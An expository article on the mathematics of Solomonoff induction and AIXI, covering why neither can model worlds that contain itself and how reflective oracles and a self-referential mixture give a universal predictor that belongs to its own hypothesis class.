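# Reflective Solomonoff Induction and Reflective AIXI

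## Why Solomonoff induction and AIXI cannot model themselves

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a mathematical ideal of prediction. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and predicts the next piece of data from the programs that still fit. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the idea from prediction to action. It is an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run either, but researchers use them to define what learning and acting well would mean if computing power were unlimited.

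The hypotheses in Solomonoff induction and AIXI are programs. No program carries out either one exactly, so no hypothesis describes a world that contains the predictor or agent itself, or another like it. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) calls this "a pretty fundamental flaw", since real environments do contain systems as powerful as the reasoner. The paper defines reflective versions of both to try to remove it.

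### Prediction with a weighted mixture

The basic task is to predict a sequence of bits. A predictor takes the history (the bits so far) and assigns a probability to each possible next bit. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities the predictor assigns to each of its bits, given the bits before it. Conversely, the probability that bit b follows string x is the probability of xb divided by the probability of x.

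Suppose a forecaster considers three hypotheses: every bit is 1 ("all ones"), the bits alternate starting with 1 ("alternating"), and each bit is a fair coin flip ("fair coin"). The forecaster gives them starting weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. After each bit, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to that bit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the sequence begins 110, the weights change as follows.

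| | Start | After 1 | After 11 | After 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 1/2 | 4/7 | 8/9 | 0 |
| Alternating | 1/4 | 2/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Forecast that the next bit is 1 | 7/8 | 9/14 | 17/18 | 1/2 |

The bottom row shows the mixture, which averages the three hypotheses' predictions using their current weights. The mixture gave the 0 a probability of only 1/18, but its probability for the whole string cannot fall below the fair coin's probability multiplied by the fair coin's starting weight of 1/4. For the string 110, the mixture's probability is 7/8 × 9/14 × 1/18 = 1/32, which is exactly 1/4 of the fair coin's probability of 1/8.

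Similarly, every mixture's probability for a string is a weighted sum with no negative terms, so it is at least the starting weight of any one hypothesis times that hypothesis's probability for the string. A predictor dominates a hypothesis if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability the hypothesis gives it, so a mixture dominates each of its hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains what this implies for accuracy when the loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual bit. On every sequence, however long, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with starting weight w by at most −log w. In the example, the mixture lost 5 bits on 110 and the fair coin lost 3, a difference of 2 bits, which equals −log₂(1/4). Because the bound does not depend on the length of the sequence, the excess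 loss cannot grow without limit. When one of the hypotheses generates the data, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

### From three hypotheses to all programs

Solomonoff's step was to put every program into the mixture. Imagine a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program p is 2 to the minus length of p. The probability that the machine's output begins with a string x is then

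M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times its weight. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that, for data from any computable source, the expected number of prediction errors is at most E plus a term of order √E, where E is the number of errors made by a predictor that knew the source from the start. Much of the attention has gone to the preference for short programs, as a formal version of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg doubts that this preference matters much. The convergence guarantee depends on dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight.

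Solomonoff induction includes all programs, even ones that loop forever after a few bits, because no program can list exactly those that always output another bit. For example, a program might flip coins and output 1 with probability 1/2, output 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise run forever without output. Its probabilities for the next bit sum to 3/4. An assignment of probabilities that allows such a shortfall is called a semimeasure, and it requires only that the probabilities of x0 and x1 sum to at most the probability of x. M is a semimeasure. Rescaling its predictions so that they sum to 1 preserves dominance but makes them less computable.

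### AIXI

An agent's outputs, unlike a predictor's, affect what it sees next. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines the setting as follows. At each step t, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the probability of each action given the history. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept given the history and the current action.

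Future rewards count according to a discount function, which attaches to each step t a weight γₜ of zero or more such that all the weights have a finite sum. Write Γₜ for the total weight from step t on. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from the current history on, divided by Γₜ so that the result lies between 0 and 1. After history h and action a, it satisfies

V(h, a) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [γₜ · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V(h, a, e)],

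where the sum runs over percepts e and r is the reward in e. With γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ, for instance, the value is half the current reward plus half the value of what follows. A reward of 1 now and 0 ever after has value 1/2. So does a reward of 0 now and 1 ever after.

AIXI does not know its environment, so it uses a universal mixture ξ of all computable environments, including those that may lose probability mass. The weights update as in the table above, except that only percepts count as evidence. As Suwandi (2026) explains in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, the policy's probability of choosing an action is the same whichever environment is the true one, so it cancels from the update. AIXI is then the policy with the highest possible value in ξ. To choose an action, it works through a tree of possible futures, averaging over percepts and taking the maximum over its own actions.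 Its actions enter the calculation only through that maximum, and the mixture contains no hypothesis about how AIXI behaves.

### How uncomputable they are

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, distinguish four levels, from easiest to hardest.

| Level | What some program can deliver |
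|---|---|
| Computable | The exact value, after which it halts |
| Estimable | A value within any margin of error stated in advance |
| Lower semicomputable | Lower bounds that rise towards the value, with no indication of how far off they are |
| Limit computable | Guesses that converge to the value, possibly moving up and down, with no indication of how far off they are |

M(x) is lower semicomputable, meaning that a computer can approximate it from below. The computer runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length of p) each time some program p has printed x. It cannot determine how far the total is from M(x), because a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print x. Lost mass causes this problem. If the probabilities of the next bit were certain to sum to 1, a lower bound on the probability of 0 would give an upper bound on the probability of 1, and the computer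 could stop once the upper and lower bounds were close enough.

Solomonoff's predictions are harder to compute than M itself. A prediction is the ratio of M(x1) to M(x), and a computer approximates both numbers from below. The estimated ratio rises when the estimate of M(x1) grows and falls when the estimate of M(x) grows, so the predictions are only limit computable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that the approximation is not guaranteed to get closer to the true value at each step.

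AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no version of it is computable, whichever universal machine supplies the weights. They also showed that, with Hutter's original definition of value and for at least some universal machines, it is not even limit computable. They attribute this to two causes. The first is that the original definition makes value conditional on the environment's continuing forever, which no finite run can confirm. The second is that two actions may have exactly the same value, like the two reward streams above that are both worth 1/2, and it is hard to establish that they are tied, even though either would do. The agent becomes limit computable if it uses the step-by-step definition of value given earlier and its policy only has to come within some small ε of the best value. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability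 as the minimum for a useful ideal, since an ordinary computer cannot approach anything above that level.

### A world that outputs the less likely bit

The uncomputability follows from a general argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of induction. Sterkenburg restates it as a conflict between requiring a predictor to learn every computable pattern and requiring the predictor itself to be computable.

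If a predictor is computable, another program can run it on the history so far at each step and output a bit to which it assigns probability at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable. After t bits, the predictor has assigned the actual string a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ, whereas the hypothesis that this program generates the sequence assigns it probability 1. To dominate that hypothesis, the predictor's probability for the string would have to stay at or above some fixed positive fraction. But 2⁻ᵗ eventually falls below any such fraction. For example, it falls below 1/1,000 after ten bits. So the predictor does not dominate every computable hypothesis, and its forecasts on this sequence never converge to the correct bits.

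The same argument applies if the program can only estimate the predictor's probabilities. If it can estimate the probability of a 1 to within 0.1, it outputs 0 when the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The predictor then gives each actual bit a probability of at most 0.6, so it gives the first t bits a probability of at most 0.6ᵗ, which is below 1/1,000 after fourteen bits.

Solomonoff's predictor dominates every program, so no program can produce the sequence that would refute it. This is possible only because the predictor is uncomputable. By the same reasoning, a world that runs the predictor and outputs the less likely bit is outside the predictor's own class. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that someone could do this to a real predictor by reading its forecast and acting against it.

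M belongs to its own class in the sense that it is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and it dominates all others in the class. But its predictions are not even lower semicomputable, as Sterkenburg shows in a short proof. If they were, a program could print 1s while computing rising lower bounds on the probability M gives to another 1. Once a bound passed 1/2, the program would print a 0 and start again. This would always happen eventually, because M learns any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 1s. The program would therefore print a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each at a point where M favored 1, which contradicts the guarantee that M learns every computable sequence. The distinction between M and its predictions matters for the repair, because the difficulty arises when a world looks up M's forecast and responds to it, not when it merely samples from M.

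Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is uncomputable uses a version of this argument with rewards. Suppose AIXI is computable. Then so is an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step from its first deviation on. This environment therefore has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. As AIXI follows its own policy, it gets reward 0 at every step, and by the convergence guarantee the value it expects from that policy tends to 0. The environment has predicted every percept perfectly, so its weight is still at least w, and so is the expected value of deviating. Eventually the expected value of following the policy falls below w, so AIXI should deviate. But AIXI can't deviate from what AIXI would do, so the assumption that it is computable leads to a contradiction.

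### Why a halting oracle does not help

Since looping programs cause the trouble, one might give the predictor a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether an ordinary program will ever finish. A machine with this oracle can compute Solomonoff's predictions to any precision.

But the predictor now uses a halting oracle, while its hypotheses are still programs without one. A world containing the predictor must also contain the oracle, so the hypothesis class still excludes that world. Expanding the class to all programs that use the halting oracle doesn't solve the problem. These programs can also loop forever, and the oracle can't determine whether they halt, because it covers only programs without an oracle. A predictor for the larger class therefore needs a stronger oracle, and the larger class excludes any world containing that predictor.

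Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, states that for any oracle that gives fixed answers, the best predictor for worlds that use it makes predictions that are limit computable with the oracle but not computable with it. A stronger oracle, one that solves the halting problem for machines using the first, makes those predictions computable. But if worlds may use the stronger oracle too, the predictions of their best predictor are again limit computable with that oracle but not computable with it. Sterkenburg reaches the same conclusion for every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard sequence of oracles in which each solves the halting problem for machines using the one below. The predictor always needs an oracle one level above the one available to the worlds it predicts.

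### What this costs an agent

The standard example from 2015 is a game between two AIXIs. *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind this work, includes the researchers' summary, which cites such a game as a situation that AIXI has no accurate model of.

Matching pennies illustrates the problem. Two players each choose a side of a coin; one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. From either player's point of view, the environment consists of the rules plus the opponent's policy. AIXI's mixture gives this environment positive weight if the opponent is a computable program, but no weight if the opponent is AIXI, because the environment is then not computable. The mixture still contains programs that imitate the opponent over any finite stretch of play, so AIXI's forecasts need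 not be bad in any given game. But there is no longer a reason to expect them to become good, because the convergence results require the true environment to be in the mixture.

Making the players computable does not solve the problem. If each predicts the other by running the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses a move. Classical game theory avoids this regress by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where each already plays a best response to the others. Wyeth and colleagues object that this does not explain why players who learn from experience would arrive at any particular equilibrium. An explanation would require each player's beliefs to give positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This is hard to meet because, as Leike, Taylor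 and Fallenstein observe, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, which here includes the other players.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor wanted a predictor and an agent no more powerful than the worlds they consider. In their first attempt, every machine shares one oracle, which can be queried about any machine, including those that use it. The oracle returns the machine's output if there is one and either bit if the machine loops. This fails because a machine can query the oracle about itself and output the opposite bit. Such a machine always halts, so the oracle must return its actual output, but whichever bit the oracle returns, the machine outputs the other. Their solution uses the reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had introduced for game theory in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). All machines still share one oracle, but it answers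 queries about the probabilities of outputs and may answer at random in cases like this one.

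## The reflective oracle and how it completes programs

A reflective oracle answers questions about oracle machines, which are programs that can flip fair coins and query the oracle. Each machine reads the history and outputs one symbol, which is a bit for most of this section. Running the machine again on the lengthened history gives the next bit. In *Multibit reflective oracles*, Fallenstein (2015) described an oracle that took questions about whole strings of output. *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that the oracle only needs to take questions about single bits, because multiplying the probabilities of successive bits gives the probability of any string.

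### The query and its two conditions

A query has three parts: a machine T, a history x and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. Roughly, it asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The oracle O answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it may choose its answer at random. T may itself query O, so T's output probabilities can depend on O's answers, including its answer to this very query. O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every T, x and p:

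- If T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, O always answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, O always answers 0.

If T is certain to output a bit, the second condition means that O answers 0 whenever the probability of a 1 is below p. When that probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and O may answer 0, answer 1 or choose between them with any probability.

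Each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness, so a machine that repeats a query gets independent answers. A full description of O therefore needs only one number for each query, the probability that the answer is 1.

### The liar machine

The liar machine is a variant of the self-querying machine that made the researchers' first attempt fail. It queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. It can query the oracle about itself because a program can contain a copy of its own source code.

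Let a be the probability that O answers 1. The liar machine then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a is below 1/2, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time, so the first condition requires a = 1, a contradiction. If a is above 1/2, the machine outputs 0 more than half the time, so the second condition requires a = 0, also a contradiction. So a must be 1/2, and the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the one case where O may answer at random.

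The random answers need not be 50/50 for other machines. If the liar machine uses a threshold of 0.7, O must answer 1 with probability 0.3, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7. A machine also can't contradict O by making more queries. Suppose it makes the original query twice and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. It then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a², which equals 1/2 when a is about 0.71. The output probability of such a machine changes continuously with a, so if neither a = 0 nor a = 1 is consistent, some value in between is.

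A machine that outputs the oracle's answer unchanged has the reverse problem, because more than one answer is consistent. If O always answers 1, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. O could also consistently always answer 0, or answer 1 half the time. The two conditions do not determine which of these a reflective oracle does.

### Machines that may never halt

Random answers resolve the liar machine, but they would not let an oracle report whether machines halt. Fallenstein's basic reason is that a machine could ask whether it runs forever, and then run forever only if the answer is no. Answering at random might settle that machine, but it fails for one that keeps asking "Do I run forever with probability greater than 1/2?" until it gets a yes, and then halts. If there is any chance of a yes, the machine is certain to get one eventually and halt, so the answer should always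 be no. But if the answer is always no, the machine runs forever, so the answer should always be yes.

A reflective oracle avoids this problem because its conditions concern only the outputs that a machine actually produces. For example, a machine might repeatedly query O about whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and output 0 as soon as O returns 1. If O had any chance of returning 1, the machine would be certain to output 0, so O would have to return 0 every time, a contradiction. O therefore always returns 0, and the machine runs forever. This violates neither condition because the machine never outputs anything.

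Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. O must answer 1 for every threshold below 0.3 and 0 for every threshold above 0.8. The two conditions do not constrain its answers in between. The definition that Kusum and Wyeth and colleagues use also requires each machine and history to have a single crossover value q, here from 0.3 to 0.8, such that O always answers 1 for thresholds below q and 0 for thresholds above it. O may answer at random only when the threshold is exactly q.

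The completion of the machine is the probability distribution that gives 1 probability q and 0 probability 1 − q. If q is 0.625, for example, the oracle has in effect added 0.325 of the missing 0.5 to the probability of a 1 and the other 0.175 to the probability of a 0. Neither bit can lose probability, so completing a machine at every history turns its semimeasure into a probability measure that gives every string at least as much probability as before. Any predictor that dominates the completion therefore also dominates the original semimeasure. A machine that always outputs a bit has no missing probability, so completion leaves it unchanged.

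The oracle's answers do not show whether it completed a program. For every threshold other than 0.625, O gives the same answers about this machine as about one that always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.625. Leike and colleagues proved that no oracle machine can decide whether ordinary programs halt if it has to work with every reflective oracle.

In earlier versions, as jessicata recounts in *Forum Digest* (2015), the oracle answered 0 to any query about a machine that might fail to halt with some oracle, which complicated the definition of a universal predictor. Completion is simpler, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls it a conceptual drawback that the oracle may divide the missing probability arbitrarily, since looping programs then contribute arbitrary predictions to a universal mixture. The paper adds that this does not matter much for prediction when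 the true source always produces another bit, because the usual convergence guarantee and loss bound still hold.

### Sampling from the completion

A completion would be of little use if no machine could produce it. The 2015 talk by Fallenstein and colleagues includes a short procedure that does so using only coin flips and the oracle. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeats three steps:

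1. Query O about T, with the midpoint of the interval as the threshold.
2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, output O's answer and stop.
3. On tails, keep the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1 and the lower half if it was 0. Then return to step 1.

The procedure takes two rounds on average, and the chance that it is still running after n rounds is 2⁻ⁿ. It never runs T, so it cannot get stuck in T's loops.

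For the machine above with q = 0.625, the first midpoint is 0.5, which is below q, so O answers 1. The second is 0.75, which is above q, so O answers 0. The interval is now 0.5 to 0.75, and its midpoint is exactly 0.625, where O may answer at random. Let a be the probability that it answers 1 there.

| Round | Chance of stopping in it | Threshold | Answer | Contribution to the probability of outputting 1 |
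|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.625 | 1 with probability a | a/8 |
| 4 onwards | 1/8 in total | Above q if the third answer was 1, below q if it was 0 | The opposite of the third answer | (1 − a)/8 |

The contributions sum to 1/2 + a/8 + (1 − a)/8 = 0.625, whatever the value of a. An answer of 1 at the boundary makes the procedure more likely to output 1 in the third round, but it also moves the search above q, where every later answer is 0. An answer of 0 does the reverse, and in each case the two effects cancel exactly.

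The same calculation works for any q because the answers are the binary digits of q, and the procedure stops at the kth digit with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The number 0.625 has two binary expansions, 0.101000… and 0.100111…, and the random answer only determines which one is used.

Without the coin flips, the procedure is a binary search that narrows q to an interval of width 2⁻ⁿ after n queries. So a machine with access to O can estimate any completed probability to within a margin chosen in advance, whereas an ordinary computer can only approach Solomonoff's predictions in the limit. The sampling procedure is itself an oracle machine that always halts, so every completion is the exact output distribution of some oracle machine. This makes it possible for a universal predictor to belong to its own class.

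### Step oracles and larger alphabets

Wyeth and colleagues use the term "step reflective oracle" for an oracle with a single crossover value for each machine and history. The looser definition that Leike and colleagues used in 2016 requires only the two conditions, so it allows any answer at each threshold in the gap left by a machine's failure to halt.

For the machine with a gap from 0.3 to 0.8, a looser oracle could answer 0 at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5, answer 1 at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8, and choose by a fair coin flip at 0.5. The binary search then converges to 0.3 if the first answer is 0 and to 0.8 if it is 1. Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as the average of the possible limits, which is 0.55 here. The sampling procedure outputs 1 with this probability. A machine can also estimate this probability by querying the oracle about the sampling procedure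 instead of the original machine. Since the sampling procedure always halts, the answers about it change from 1 to 0 at a single point, 0.55.

The looser definition works for bits because the completed probability of a 0 is by definition one minus that of a 1. With more than two symbols, a query must also name the symbol it concerns, and the completed probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose a machine should output A, B or C but always runs forever. If each symbol only had to meet the two conditions separately, the oracle could set the crossover value for each at 0.9, and the three "probabilities" would sum to 2.7. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require the oracle to have one crossover value per symbol, each at least as large as the machine's own probability of outputting that symbol, and require these values to sum to 1. Leike and colleagues avoided the issue by encoding percepts as strings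 of bits and giving their agents only two actions.

With agents, a policy outputs actions and an environment outputs percepts. If a program sometimes fails to halt, the missing probability should therefore go to actions if the program is a policy and to percepts if it is an environment. Wyeth and colleagues handle both cases with a single typed oracle, in which every symbol is either an action or a percept, because two separate oracles would each have to answer queries about machines that query the other. The crossover values sum to 1 over the actions and, separately, over the percepts, and the symbol named in a query determines which completion applies.

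A typed oracle treats an output of the wrong type as a failure to halt. For example, suppose the possible actions are "left" and "right", and a policy's program outputs "left" with probability 0.5, "right" with probability 0.2 and a percept with probability 0.3. The oracle then divides the 0.3 between "left" and "right". The same method works when several players have different sets of actions, if each set has its own type.

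### Existence and choice of oracle

*Reflective Oracles* proves that reflective oracles exist. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit computable, and Wyeth and colleagues extended this result to step oracles for any finite alphabet. There are many reflective oracles, because they may complete the same looping machine differently, and the choice of oracle can affect what an agent does when its environment runs a copy of that agent. Not all reflective oracles are limit computable, because every possible completion of a machine that runs forever without making any queries, however uncomputable, occurs in some reflective oracle.

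## Building a universal predictor that belongs to its own class

For a fixed reflective oracle O, the reflective class is the set of completions of all oracle machines that use O. Leike and colleagues defined it in 2016 by listing these machines as T₁, T₂, T₃, … and taking as hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, …, where νₖ is the completion of Tₖ. A universal predictor for this class must dominate every νₖ and also be one of them.

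### A class that a program can list

A program can list all the machines by going through their source codes in order of length, and each machine has a completion. The list of completions includes every probability measure that an oracle machine can sample, because completion doesn't change a machine that always outputs a bit. It includes nothing else, because each completion can be sampled by some oracle machine. Many programs produce the same measure, so the list contains duplicates, but their weights in a mixture add up.

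No program can list the computable measures in this way. If one could, another program could average the listed measures with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, to any precision, because measures far down the list barely affect the average. The average would be a computable predictor that dominates every computable measure, which Putnam's argument rules out. Like the reflective class, Solomonoff's class avoids this problem by including programs that loop, but it has no oracle to fill in the probability they lose.

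Putnam's argument does not refute a universal predictor for the reflective class. The class does contain a machine that queries the oracle O about the predictor's forecast and outputs the less likely bit. But the argument requires that machine's output to be certain, and the machine is no better at evading prediction than the liar machine.

### How large the class is

Wyeth and colleagues proved that the reflective class contains every estimable measure, for any choice of reflective oracle O. Given an estimable measure μ, a machine can read the history x and output bit b with probability μ(xb)/μ(x), without querying O. If μ(x) is 0, the machine may run forever, and O will complete its output distribution arbitrarily. This is harmless because it affects only continuations of a string that already has probability 0.

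The class also contains measures that are not estimable. One is the universal predictor constructed below, which dominates every computable measure and so cannot be computable. But Wyeth and colleagues showed that if O is limit computable, then so are the next-bit probabilities of every hypothesis in the class.

Even then, the class does not contain every limit-computable measure. The universal predictor can model worlds that use its own oracle, but not every world that uses a halting oracle. A program with a halting oracle can compute a limit-computable O, and therefore the predictor's forecasts, to any precision. At each step, it can output a bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most 0.6. The resulting sequence is limit computable, but the predictor does not dominate it, so it lies outside the class.

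Other choices of O give very different classes. For each way of completing a silently looping machine, some reflective oracle completes it that way, so every probability measure belongs to some oracle's reflective class. No single oracle's class contains every measure, because there are uncountably many measures but only countably many machines. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any measures besides the estimable ones belong to every oracle's class.

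### Rejection sampling

A machine in the reflective class starts afresh for each bit and has only the history to go on. To generate a sequence from a mixture, it therefore has to draw a new hypothesis for each bit, using weights updated on the history. It cannot use the simplest method, which is to draw one hypothesis at the start and let it produce all the bits.

The 2015 talk by Fallenstein and colleagues does this with rejection sampling. Given a history x, the predictor takes three steps:

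1. Draw a machine T at random according to the prior.
2. Keep T with the probability that its completion gives to x. Otherwise, return to step 1.
3. Sample a bit from the completion of T on x, and output it.

The predictor can carry out step 2 by sampling, without an exact calculation. It samples a bit from T's completion at the start of x, another after the first bit of x, and so on, and keeps T only if every sampled bit matches the corresponding bit of x.

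The forecaster with three hypotheses from the first section shows why this works. After the history 11, the procedure gives the following.

| | Starting weight | Probability of 11 | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| Alternating | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/9 |

Each product is the chance that a single attempt draws that row's hypothesis and keeps it. The products sum to 9/16, so the procedure needs 16/9 attempts on average. The last column gives the chance that the procedure eventually keeps that row's hypothesis. These chances match the weights that the forecaster reached by updating, so the procedure outputs 1 with probability 17/18, as the mixture does.

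With the full reflective class, a long history may require an extremely large number of attempts. The fair coin is in the class and gives every history a positive probability, so the procedure still halts with probability 1 and completion leaves it unchanged. The exact Bayesian mixture therefore belongs to the reflective class, and it dominates each νₖ by a factor equal to the weight of νₖ.

This construction requires a prior that a machine can sample from, so the weights must be estimable and sum to 1. For example, the predictor can give Tₖ the weight 2⁻ᵏ by flipping a coin until it lands heads and taking the number of flips as k. Weights that decrease with the length of a machine's source code in a fixed programming language can also meet these requirements.

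A comment on *single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that the construction does not cover the prior usually associated with Solomonoff induction, which gives T the weight 2^(−K(T)), where K(T) is the length of the shortest program that prints T's source code. Source code that includes a table of a million zeros is long, but a short program can print it, so the machine gets far more weight than it would if the weight were based on the length of its source code. This prior is only lower semicomputable. A computer can keep finding shorter programs that print T, and raise T's weight each time, but it can't determine when it has found the shortest.

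Lower semicomputable weights that sum to exactly 1 are always estimable, because lower bounds on the other weights give an upper bound on any one of them. The difficult priors are therefore those whose weights sum to less than 1 by an amount that no program can compute.

### Why a prior with missing weight breaks it

Suppose W, the total weight of the prior, is 3/4. A procedure that draws Tₖ with probability wₖ then has a 1/4 chance of running forever on each attempt. If the weighted sum of the hypotheses' probabilities for a 20-bit history is 2⁻²⁰, each attempt has only about a one-in-a-million chance of keeping a machine, so the procedure outputs a bit in about one run in 262,000. O would still complete it, but the forecasts would depend almost entirely on O's arbitrary completion, and dominance would not be guaranteed.

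The alternative is to calculate the forecasts directly. Write S(x) for the weighted sum, so that

S(x) = Σₖ wₖ · νₖ(x).

The forecast for bit b is S(xb)/S(x). To output b with this probability, a machine needs only lower bounds that rise towards it. Wyeth and colleagues give a routine for this. The machine uses coin flips to choose a random point between 0 and 1, digit by digit. Meanwhile, it labels pieces of that interval as the bounds rise. If the first lower bounds are 0.2 for a 1 and 0.1 for a 0, it labels the piece from 0 to 0.2 "1" and the piece from 0.2 to 0.3 "0". If the bounds then rise to 0.3 and 0.4, it adds a "1" piece from 0.3 to 0.4 and a "0" piece from 0.4 to 0.7. As soon as the random point is certain to lie in a labeled piece, the machine outputs that label. If the bounds never rise further and the point is 0.85, the machine runs forever.

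The routine cannot take back a piece, since the machine may already have output its label. It therefore fails for S(xb)/S(x), whose estimate can fall as well as rise, as with Solomonoff's original predictions. The estimate can fall because even a machine with access to O can only approximate the weights from below. Wyeth and colleagues note that it is not known whether any oracle machine samples from the forecasts S(xb)/S(x), and without such a machine O has nothing to complete. Dividing S by W to make up for the missing weight does not help, because W can also be approximated only from below.

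### A machine that uses its own completion

The solution is to divide by something other than S(x). Leike and colleagues had the idea in 2016, when they updated the weights by dividing by the completed mixture instead of the mixture itself. Wyeth and colleagues turned this into an explicit program, Q. Let ξ be the completion of Q. Given a history x, Q takes three steps:

1. Obtain the source code of Q.
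2. Compute rising lower bounds on S(xb)/ξ(x) for each bit b.
3. Run the interval routine on these bounds.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that step 1 is possible. Like the liar machine, Q needs its own code only to query O about itself.

In step 2, Q computes rising lower bounds on S(xb) by approximating the weights wₖ from below, estimating each νₖ(xb) to any precision by binary search with queries about Tₖ, and adding more and more machines to the sum. For the denominator, Q uses binary search with queries about itself to estimate the probability that ξ gave to each successive bit of x, then multiplies the results. This bounds ξ(x) from above as well as below, whereas Q can bound S(x) only from below. Dividing the lower bound on S(xb) by the upper bound on ξ(x) gives a lower bound on the ratio, which rises to the true value as both bounds improve.

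In step 3, Q outputs b with probability exactly S(xb)/ξ(x). If the probabilities for the two bits sum to less than 1, Q sometimes runs forever, and O assigns the missing probability to the two bits. The completed distribution is ξ, which belongs to the reflective class because Q is an oracle machine.

### The proof of dominance

Completion never lowers the probability of a bit, so ξ(b | x) is at least S(xb)/ξ(x). Therefore

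ξ(xb) = ξ(x) · ξ(b | x) ≥ ξ(x) · S(xb)/ξ(x) = S(xb) ≥ wₖ · νₖ(xb) for every k.

The denominator cancels, so ξ dominates every hypothesis in the class by the factor wₖ, just as an ordinary mixture would.

The interval routine works only if the two output probabilities sum to at most 1, so that both pieces fit between 0 and 1. The hypotheses νₖ lose no probability, so S(x0) + S(x1) = S(x), and the output probabilities sum to S(x)/ξ(x). The routine therefore needs ξ(x) to be at least S(x). This holds for the empty history, where ξ is 1 and S is W. If it holds for x, then Q works correctly on x, and by the inequality above it also holds for x0 and x1, so it holds for histories of every length. Since S(x) is always positive, ξ(x) is too, and Q never divides by 0.

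Wyeth and colleagues state the algorithm for policies. The history contains both actions and percepts, but νₖ(x) is the product of only the action probabilities, or of only the percept probabilities when the algorithm is used for an environment model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines a similar predictor for "universes", which generate actions and percepts as a single sequence.

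### Why the construction is not circular

Q's output depends on ξ, which is the completion of Q. This causes no difficulty for the denominator, ξ(x), because it depends only on forecasts for bits already in x, each made from a shorter history. The recursion ends at the empty history, which has probability 1 by definition. Q queries O instead of running a copy of itself, because a copy might loop and would give only lower bounds on its output probabilities, while O's answers give both upper and lower bounds.

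The numerator contains a second self-reference because the list of machines includes Q. S(xb) therefore has a term for ξ, which depends on the forecast that Q is making. Suppose Q's own weight is 0.1, and the other hypotheses contribute 0.45 to the probability of a 1 and 0.27 to the probability of a 0. If the completed probability of a 1 is q, then Q outputs 1 with probability 0.45 + 0.1q and 0 with probability 0.27 + 0.1(1 − q). Completion must not lower the probability of either bit, so O may use any q from 0.5 to 0.7. The proof that reflective oracles exist guarantees that O has consistent values for all machines and histories at once, including this case.

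### Why the result may differ from the normalized mixture

If the weights sum to 1, ξ equals the Bayesian mixture S. If they sum to less than 1, ξ need not equal S/W, the mixture after rescaling the weights to sum to 1. Wyeth and colleagues caution that their method may not preserve the ratios between the forecasts.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the class contained only the forecaster's three hypotheses, each with three-quarters of its earlier weight. Then S(1) = 21/32 and S(0) = 3/32, with 8/32 missing. The normalized mixture assigns probability 28/32 to a 1. O may assign a 1 any probability from 21/32 (if all of the missing part goes to 0) to 29/32 (if all of it goes to 1).

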